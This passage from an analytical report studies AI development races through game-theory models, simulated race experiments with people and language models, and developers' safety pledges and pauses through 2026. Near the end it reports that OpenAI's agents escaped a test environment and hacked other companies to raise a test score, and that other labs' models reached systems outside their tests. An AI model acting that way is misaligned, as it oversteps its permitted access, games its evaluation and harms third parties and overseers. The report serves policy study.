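| **A paces** | 3, 3 | −20d, 4 − 20d |
| **A races** | 4 − 20d, −20d | 2 − 20d, 2 − 20d |

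If B paces, racing is worth 4 − 20d to A, and pacing is worth 3. A developer that estimates d at below 5 per cent is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one that estimates it at above that is in an assurance game. The two developers could see the same technology and market and differ only in their estimates of d.

The answer also depends on whether one developer's restraint makes a disaster less likely when the other races. In the matrix, it does not. If each racing developer instead added half the risk, a lone racer would cause a disaster with probability d/2. The next table compares the two assumptions.

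| Chance of disaster if both race (d) | Trust needed if one racer is as dangerous as two | Trust needed if one racer is half as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | No level is enough | No level is enough |
| 8% | 0.77 | No level is enough |
| 12% | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.33 | None |

If the danger is the same whether one developer races or both do, racing is always the best response to a racing rival, as in RAND's model. If each developer that races adds its own risk, a high enough risk makes pacing the better choice whatever the rival does. The danger then works like the outside penalty in the earlier calculations, because a developer that races lowers its own expected payoff.

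The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If a developer counted a disaster as a loss of 5 instead of 20, d would have to exceed 20 per cent before the matrix became an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh assume in their model of the safety threshold that firms care only about their own lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. A company's directors and the public could therefore agree on the probability of a disaster but value the loss so differently that their payoffs describe different games.

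A developer therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma if it thinks disaster is unlikely or expects to bear little of the loss, but not if it expects that racing would ruin the winner too.

### More than two developers

With several developers, each has less influence over the total risk and more rivals to beat. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how these two effects combine. The model covers a "takeoff" period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the prize and every company's value.

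Gan's main example has three developers. Finishing a month earlier raises a developer's expected payoff by about 2.75 per cent, with 0.25 coming from being paid sooner and 2.5 from a better chance at the prize. If only one developer slows down, the total hazard falls by a third as much as it would if all three did. A developer deciding alone will therefore accept another month's delay only if the same delay by all three would reduce the total hazard by at least 8.25 percentage points. A common rule slows everyone equally and leaves their chances at the prize unchanged, so extending it by a month is worthwhile if the hazard falls by at least 0.25 points.

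| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
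| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The resulting probabilities are therefore not forecasts. The comparisons between rows are more informative, though they also depend on these inputs. Removing the prize for speed closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule if that is the first change Gan makes, but only 39 per cent if each developer already takes full account of the risk it adds.

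The finding that more developers mean more danger has some independent support. In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, and they also find that adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed and increases the risk.

In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a slower pace without an outside enforcer. The results differ mainly because Gan's developers each choose one level of research for the whole period, so they cannot punish a breach by racing in return. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can, provided they see the breach soon enough. A voluntary agreement therefore becomes more plausible as developers get better at observing one another, and Gan's result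 is a reasonable guide to what happens if they cannot.

Rules that cover safety but not speed may achieve less than they appear to. In Gan's model, when all developers must spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety instead of 5, they increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent, still far above the 6 per cent under the common rule. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, and Gan expects it to have the same weakness.

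### Open models, states and disagreement about risk

Two-player models leave out companies that have not joined an agreement but can build on the work of those that have. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run or modify it. Publishing could slow a race or speed it up. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and Gan calculates that they would slow down to the pace of the common rule. But in practice developers publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish. A published model could also help an outsider catch up while members of an agreement hold back.

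The models also treat companies and states separately. In RAND's model, governments direct their companies, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms act without any government. In reality, American developers might be willing to slow down together but refuse because they expect Chinese developers to carry on, and Chinese developers might reason the same way. An agreement would then need trust both between companies and between governments.

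How much the second kind matters depends on what China is trying to do. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to start racing. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not independent, and public behaviour would not reveal a secret programme. But their warning does not depend on their view of China's present aims, because a country that expects its rival to race has more reason to race itself.

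Most of the models also assume that everyone agrees about the risk. Abraham and colleagues list this among their model's limitations, since countries may judge the same evidence differently. Rendall and colleagues expect even responsible developers to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one could determine the outcome.

The matrix shows how this could happen. Suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 12 per cent and B puts it at 2 per cent. A would pace if it trusted B enough. But B gets 3.6 from racing against a developer that paces and only 3 from pacing too. One developer with B's estimate is enough to make both race. Evidence that convinced B of A's estimate would turn the game into an assurance game for both. An expected penalty of more than 0.6 for racing would do the same. If B saw no risk, the penalty would have to be more than 1.

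## Experiments with simulated AI races

In the mathematical models, a developer's choice follows from its payoffs and its beliefs about its rivals. In two experiments published in 2026, researchers set the payoffs of a simple AI race and observed what the players chose. The players in the first experiment were people, and those in the second were language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

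### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired each with a stranger. Each person played a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

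In each round, each player got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split this prize. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race, a risk the loser did not face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

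In a single round of this game, two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones, so the round is not a prisoner's dilemma. Individual and joint interest conflict only over a whole race. The table shows one player's expected points in a nine-round race, calculated from the rules.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
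| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Choosing Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the two higher risks, racing throughout is ruinous for both players. But a single Unsafe choice beats a rival who always chooses Safe and adds only a ninth of the maximum risk, so the temptation to cheat a little is large in all three groups.

Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main regressions cover 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round on.

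Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but both groups chose it 56 per cent of the time. They also expected people's attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not.

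The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after the first results did not match their model. This group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the other groups was significant in a simple comparison but not in the main regressions. The groups also played at different times, and 69 per cent of the late group came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the other groups. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how far a larger private risk restrains people.

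### Copying the rival and falling behind

The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. They had not registered these analyses in advance, so the results are hypotheses for a new experiment to test.

People chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so, which is the clearest pattern in the results. In the main regression, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. This resembles the tit-for-tat play common in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. However, two players in the same race may also behave alike for other reasons. To allow for this, a second analysis gives each pair its own general tendency to choose Unsafe. The odds ratio is then 1.3, just short of statistical significance.

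The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a lead of one step reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely significant, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first choice. But after a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates show leaders as slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. One possible reason is that frequent Unsafe choices put a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to race from the start.

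The players' risk also differed from the danger in most models of an AI race, where a disaster is shared. In the experiment, a setback hurt only a winner who had taken the risk, so any player could avoid it by choosing Safe or by losing. In a shared disaster, a developer that holds back can still be ruined by one that does not. It therefore has more reason to want an agreement, but holding back alone protects it less. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

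The players chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though after every round they had accurate information about each other's conduct, better than AI developers have. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that openness is enough to stop a race. The players might have chosen Unsafe even more often without this information, but no group played without it.

### Language models in the same race

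In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each in 30 races against a copy of itself. Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote this paper, so the two papers are not independent.

Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often, 17 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 per cent of the time, close to the 56 per cent for humans. Google's three models, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

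The next table shows how the share of Unsafe choices made by people and by five of the models changed with the maximum risk. The human figures leave out the first round.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
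| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models raced less as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so its average of 33 per cent is a poor guide to any of its races. Its restraint may also depend on its opponent. Two copies of a model with the same instructions are likely to make the same choice, which makes mutual restraint easier than between different models.

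People varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues matched the first five rounds of every race against 11 common patterns and found all 11 among the human players. Claude Opus 5's races all fitted just two, both of which began with both players choosing Safe. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but its behaviour differed, and more than half of its races fitted none of the common patterns.

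Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in races with more companies.

| Share of Unsafe choices | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

These figures do not support the prediction of some mathematical models that more competitors make a race more dangerous. Neither tested model's share rose steadily with the number of companies, and adding companies also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

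A language model can also give a valid answer without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs 17 per cent. When the researchers retold the same game through different stories, the model's share of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. The newer models may follow the game better, but they were not given this test.

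### Sanctions among language models

The race had no means of enforcement. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Gürerk's experiment, in which players choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with the same 20 tokens a round and the same punishments as Gürerk's participants. A copy rewarded another by giving it one of its own tokens.

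The experiments were run between January and March 2025 with models that are now old. The top four in the table are conventional models, and the rest are "reasoning" models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 41.4 |
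| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 39.8 |

The conventional models contributed more, and most of them nearly always chose sanctions, but they relied much less on punishment than people do. Gürerk's participants punished 1.66 times for every reward, while no model punished more often than it rewarded. GPT-4o never punished, which is why it earned the most even though Llama contributed far more. At the other extreme, o3-mini at high effort earned less than the 40 tokens that each copy would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Without punishment, the same contributions would have produced about 47.5 tokens. The results for o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview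 each come from a single run.

None of the GPT-4o copies were free riders, so the game did not test whether they would punish one. Their high earnings therefore do not show that a group can do without punishment.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared six sizes of Qwen 2.5 with people in the public-goods game that Herrmann and his co-authors had used. The possibility of punishment raised people's contributions but slightly lowered the models'. Without punishment, people's contributions fell over the ten rounds, while the models' stayed level or rose. The models cooperated more when the instructions said the game had no fixed end, but they did not defect in a round they knew was the last. Teo concludes that the models recognise a type of game and stick to a habit associated with it, instead of working out what to do as the game develops. If so,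 a sanction that changes the payoffs may not affect such a model's choices the way it would affect a person's.

### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game, and were told to earn as many points as possible for themselves. In one-shot games the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning, and only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated.

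This casts some doubt on the idea that reasoning itself makes models selfish. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models no goal, so the instructions may explain part of the difference in results between the two experiments.

Tewolde and colleagues then added several kinds of institution. A *mediator* plays on behalf of everyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all the players can read. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, it could cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. With the payoffs from the running example, a player who delegates gets 3 if the other also delegates, and never does worse than it would by defecting itself. A player who trusts the mediator can therefore delegate without trusting the other player.

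A *contract* sets payments between the players based on what they do. If a defector had to pay a cooperator 2.5, the defector's payoff, T, would fall from 4 to 1.5 and the cooperator's, S, would rise from 0 to 2.5. Cooperating would then be better whatever the other player did. In the experiment, the models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

The next table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users kept switching to the models that earned more.

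| Institution | Mixed group of models | After users switch to better earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with each partner's record | 32% | not simulated |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners too | 23% | not simulated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Competition between models made cooperation rarer without an institution and almost universal with one. This fits the theory that selfish players will cooperate if the rules make it worthwhile. But a contract can increase the total gain while some parties gain much less than others. Compared with what they would have earned if everyone had defected, both versions of Gemini gained more on average under contracts than they would have from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only a little over half as much as it would have from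 full cooperation.

Two results differ from what theory predicts for rational players. The models did no better with fuller records, which should help players tell retaliation from an unprovoked breach. Raising the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 also made little difference to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas experienced human players respond strongly to the prospect of future rounds.

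The software carried out every contract and every mediator's plan exactly, so τ was 1 in the report's terms. The experiment therefore shows how models act when enforcement never fails, whereas real companies would have to decide whether to trust their enforcer.

### Executives and AI agents

The race experiment with human participants is limited evidence about the people who run AI companies. Its participants were 28 years old on average, played anonymously for a bonus of at most £5, and answered to no board, regulator or investor. The share of Unsafe choices probably depends on these conditions. The tendency to follow a rival is more likely to carry over to executives, since it also appears in many other repeated games. Executives might even have stronger reasons to follow a rival than the participants had, because they could lose customers or staff to a faster competitor.

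Companies may also let AI agents negotiate or make decisions for them. A model's average in the race is then less informative than how its choices change with its instructions. Pham and colleagues added to the prompt a sentence describing how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 82 points for Claude Opus 5. A company that knew which model its rival used would still know little about how the rival's agent would behave unless it also knew the agent's instructions.

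The models are poor substitutes for executives because they vary less than people do and a change of wording can alter their choices. Most of the models tested were also small or are now old, so the results are weak evidence about more capable agents that companies might trust with large decisions. Contracts among models are the most relevant case for such agents, because software can automatically enforce some agreements between them.

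### A race with an inspector

Neither race experiment let the players talk, sign a treaty or submit to inspection, and no published race game seems to test an inspector who can impose penalties. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) comes closest, simulating six competing AI providers and a regulator that can order audits. But the audits were only advisory in every run it reports, and the providers' instructions did not mention the regulator's interventions. Providers could learn of an intervention only through its effects, so the simulation does not test whether the prospect of a penalty deters them.

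Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, commitments or a coordinated slowdown to their game. The payoffs indicate how strong an inspector would have to be. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice in a nine-round race raises a player's expected earnings by 50 points at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, by 44 at 60 per cent and by 40 at 90 per cent. If an inspector saw every choice and could fine an Unsafe player 100 points, the same amount as the prize, the fine would remove the gain only if the player's τ were at least 0.5, 0.44 or 0.4 at those three risk levels. An experimenter could test this by varying how often the inspector imposes the fine and asking players beforehand whether they expect it to be imposed and whether they think their rival expects it.

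## What AI developers have promised and done

Since 2023, AI developers have made public promises about safety. Most of these promises carry no fine if broken, so the developers' record of keeping them is some evidence of whether promises hold without enforcement.

How much a promise should raise a rival's trust depends on how much it requires the developer to give up. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A is a conditional cooperator and a 50 per cent chance that A is an opportunist, which would use its rivals' restraint to pull ahead. Either type would sign a pledge that required no sacrifice, so A's signature shouldn't change B's estimate. Now suppose 60 per cent of conditional cooperators would take a step that required a large sacrifice, but only 20 per cent of opportunists would. If B sees A take that step, B should raise its estimate that A is a conditional cooperator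 to 75 per cent. If B cannot check whether A took it, B should raise its estimate by less or not at all.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the White House fact sheet. The companies promised, among other things, to test their systems before release, share information about risks and protect their model weights from theft. None of the commitments limited how fast a company could develop AI. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

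Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outside experts test its models, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

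The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report on models' abilities, limits and safety | 64% |
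| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models for dangers | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The score for labelling is inflated because companies that make no audio or images received full marks automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 per cent. The paper's abstract gives the score for protecting model weights as 17 per cent instead of 23. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed scores but is listed in the text as having zero.

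A company may have kept its word and still scored low, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A high score can also be generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct conflicted with the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores therefore measure how much outsiders could confirm, which is what matters to a rival deciding whom to trust.

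Companies did best at keeping promises that also suited their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving a US government institute direct access to their models to assess risks. This fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that parties readily comply with agreements that require little of them.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Wang and her co-authors suspect that the earliest signatories were already working in ways that matched the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. The forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies keep such commitments, so its members may have learned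 from one another. But they are also the largest developers of advanced models, with more staff for safety work and more reason to do it.

To find out whether the commitments changed anything, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed. They could produce some of these by applying the same 30 questions to older documents. So far, the study shows that outsiders could confirm about half of what the companies had promised a year or more earlier.

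### A pause that nobody took

In March 2023, four months before the first White House commitments, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including well-known AI researchers. The signatories wanted the pause to include all the main developers and outsiders to be able to verify it. If the companies did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a pause.

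No developer paused and no government imposed a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

A developer that expected its rivals to keep training had little reason to stop, whether it was in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a different explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later models. If he is right, a joint pause would have been worth no more to the developers than a race, and they were not in a prisoner's dilemma. But he gave this explanation three years later, and his own company would have had to stop too.

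### Promises that depend on rivals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers made a promise that was much stronger on paper. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that 20 companies signed the commitments, including the Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. Each company agreed to define a level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

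Keeping this promise could be extremely expensive, but each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it. The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they will do this. Publishing a framework was easy to do and to check, yet eight of the 20 companies had not done it, including all three Chinese companies.

Some of the companies that published frameworks reserved the right to do less if their rivals were less careful. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of the framework's measures could depend on whether other developers adopted similar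 ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed and announce publicly what it is doing.

These clauses put conditional cooperation in writing. In theory, they could discourage developers from cutting corners, because a developer that did so could expect its rivals to follow. But each developer decides for itself whether its rivals' safeguards are good enough, and it usually cannot see all of them. One mistaken judgement could therefore set off a series of retaliations, as in tit for tat. OpenAI's promise to announce any change reduces this risk a little, since a rival could dispute the reason for the change.

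Anthropic loosened its policy further in February 2026. It had previously promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from stronger measures it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be correct, but the company rewrote its own promise as keeping it became more expensive, and no outside body could object.

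### Statements of support in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. It said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did so. A commentary by Downes (2026), also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes the company's view that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

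This statement requires no action from Anthropic until rivals slow down in a way that Anthropic can verify. Developers have no agreed way to verify a slowdown, so no rival can yet meet the condition, and Anthropic cannot break the promise. The statement would be more useful if a reliable check existed, because each developer could then slow down knowing what the others had said they would do.

The employees' petition of July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked for tools for slowing down but did not ask any company to slow down before these tools existed. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, as did several of Anthropic's founders, including Amodei.

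John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Many employees may have worried privately about the race while assuming that their rivals did not. By signing together, they gave each company some reason to think its rivals were more likely to cooperate. The effect is limited, because they signed as individuals and a chief scientist does not usually decide alone how fast a company develops its models. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate now, rather than wait for the government.

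The subject became more urgent in July, when OpenAI revealed a serious accident. Its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a test. In September Amodei wrote that a similar group of more capable agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that every leading developer admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training.

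Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026). Connor Martin, a fellow at the council, thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Agreeing with an essay did not commit any of them to any particular speed, so outsiders had nothing to check.

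It was not entirely free, however. Shares in AI companies fell that week, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its sale until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Giving up a large source of money for safety is a more convincing signal than signing a statement. But OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the delay may not have left it short of money.

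Amodei's later writing makes Anthropic's June statement harder to interpret. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The June statement and the November essay are compatible if he expects that rivals will never pause in a way anyone can verify. Still, a rival who had read both would have some reason to doubt that Anthropic would join a full pause, and more reason to believe it would accept a slower pace.

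### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI is the only developer known to have paused some of its work on advanced models for safety reasons in this period. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

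These pauses were a greater sacrifice than a statement, because a developer that stops training loses time to its rivals. They show that a developer can pause briefly on its own despite competition. But OpenAI had just lost control of its own models, and carrying on might have damaged its business more, so it may not have been showing restraint towards its competitors. The September pause also did not cover products. On 29 September, while it was still in force, OpenAI launched a new personal assistant at its annual conference for software developers.

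The public learned about the pauses mainly from OpenAI, and rivals had no regular procedure for confirming that training had stopped. There is no public sign that another developer paused in response. This is a weak test of whether rivals would reciprocate, because the longest pause with known dates lasted about two weeks and OpenAI made none of them conditional on what others did. Anthropic had said it would expect to slow down if others *verifiably* did, but one company's report of its own brief stop hardly meets that condition.

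### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. The text is one page long, and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or paraphrases most of it. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control.

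| Layer | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack other systems |
| An internal team | Check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess separately whether the controls work |
| An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from everyone above and ensure that the company fixes any problems |

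This is a chain of guards like those Hurwicz described, and it ends with the company's own board. Directors have some reason to act, since a serious accident could destroy the company or expose them to lawsuits. But they also answer to shareholders who may want the company to move faster. The published descriptions mention no duty to show the reports to rivals, the government or the public, so an auditor could find a serious breach without other developers learning of it.

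The accord also has no penalties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Nobody is responsible for penalising a breach, so rivals have little reason to give the accord a τ much above zero.

Compliance may not be very expensive either. The accord allows companies to develop AI as fast as they like, and large companies already have auditors and board committees for other purposes. Three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had recently admitted that their models had reached or broken into systems outside their tests, so they needed better controls anyway.

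The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because an outside auditor who examines whether controls work can learn more than researchers who search a company's website. But it does not specify what would count as adequate controls or give the public a way to verify them, two weaknesses that Wang and her co-authors had criticised the year before. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, have not signed the accord, nor have any Chinese developers.

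The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could prove more useful than the rest of the accord. In Keohane's account of institutions, rivals who meet regularly can agree on what counts as a breach before anyone commits one. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as an achievement that needed little more. Developers therefore had no clear reason to expect penalties to follow.

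According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people at OpenAI spotted the danger, but nobody made the executives listen. Under the accord, the board committee would be responsible for making executives listen, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was doing so.

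### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. They had begun work by November, according to Amodei.

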